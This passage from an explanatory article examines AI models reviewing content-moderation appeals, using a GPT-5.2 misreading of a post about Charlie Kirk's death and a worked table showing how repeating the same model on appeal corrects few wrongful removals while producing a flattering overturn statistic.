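An appeal can correct a mistake only if the second judge can see what the first one missed. One of the 45 disputes concerned a mock notification that the American activist Charlie Kirk had "started a live video", with a skeleton burning in hell. GPT-5.2 took it for an insult to a living man, but Kirk had been shot dead in September 2025 and the joke was about his death. The case file did not mention the killing, and the model may not have known about it. A first-line model that did not know of his death would misread the post in the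 same way, and an appeal to the same model would fail however well it reasoned. Gradoni and Magnini propose looking up the people named in a post and adding a short factual note to the file.

The 1,950 appeals in the earlier example, 1,000 of them from wrongly treated users, show how shared mistakes affect the statistics. Suppose one platform gives all the appeals to a perfect reviewer. A second uses a different model, which repeats 60% of the first model's mistakes and wrongly restores 5% of the justified removals. A third runs the original model again with the same prompt, and 2% of its verdicts change, about as many as in the Delft test of Llama 3.

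| Who decides the appeals | Wrongful removals corrected | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 1,000 of 1,000 | 51% |
| Different model | 400 of 1,000 | 23% |
| Same model, same prompt | 20 of 1,000 | 2% |

The third platform has the worst procedure but could report the most flattering figure, that its first decisions survive 98% of appeals. More than half of the users whose appeals it rejected had done nothing wrong.

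Article 20 forbids the third arrangement in its pure form, but an employee who approves the model's second verdict within seconds would produce nearly the same numbers. A model is more useful on appeal if it does not see the first verdict and receives new information, above all the user's explanation and the rest of the thread. The user has an interest in the outcome and the explanation may be false, so somebody still has to check it.

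A platform could check whether its appeals work by conducting a blind review of 100 randomly chosen rejected complaints. The review would take only about 17 hours, and on the third platform it would find about 51 wrongful removals.
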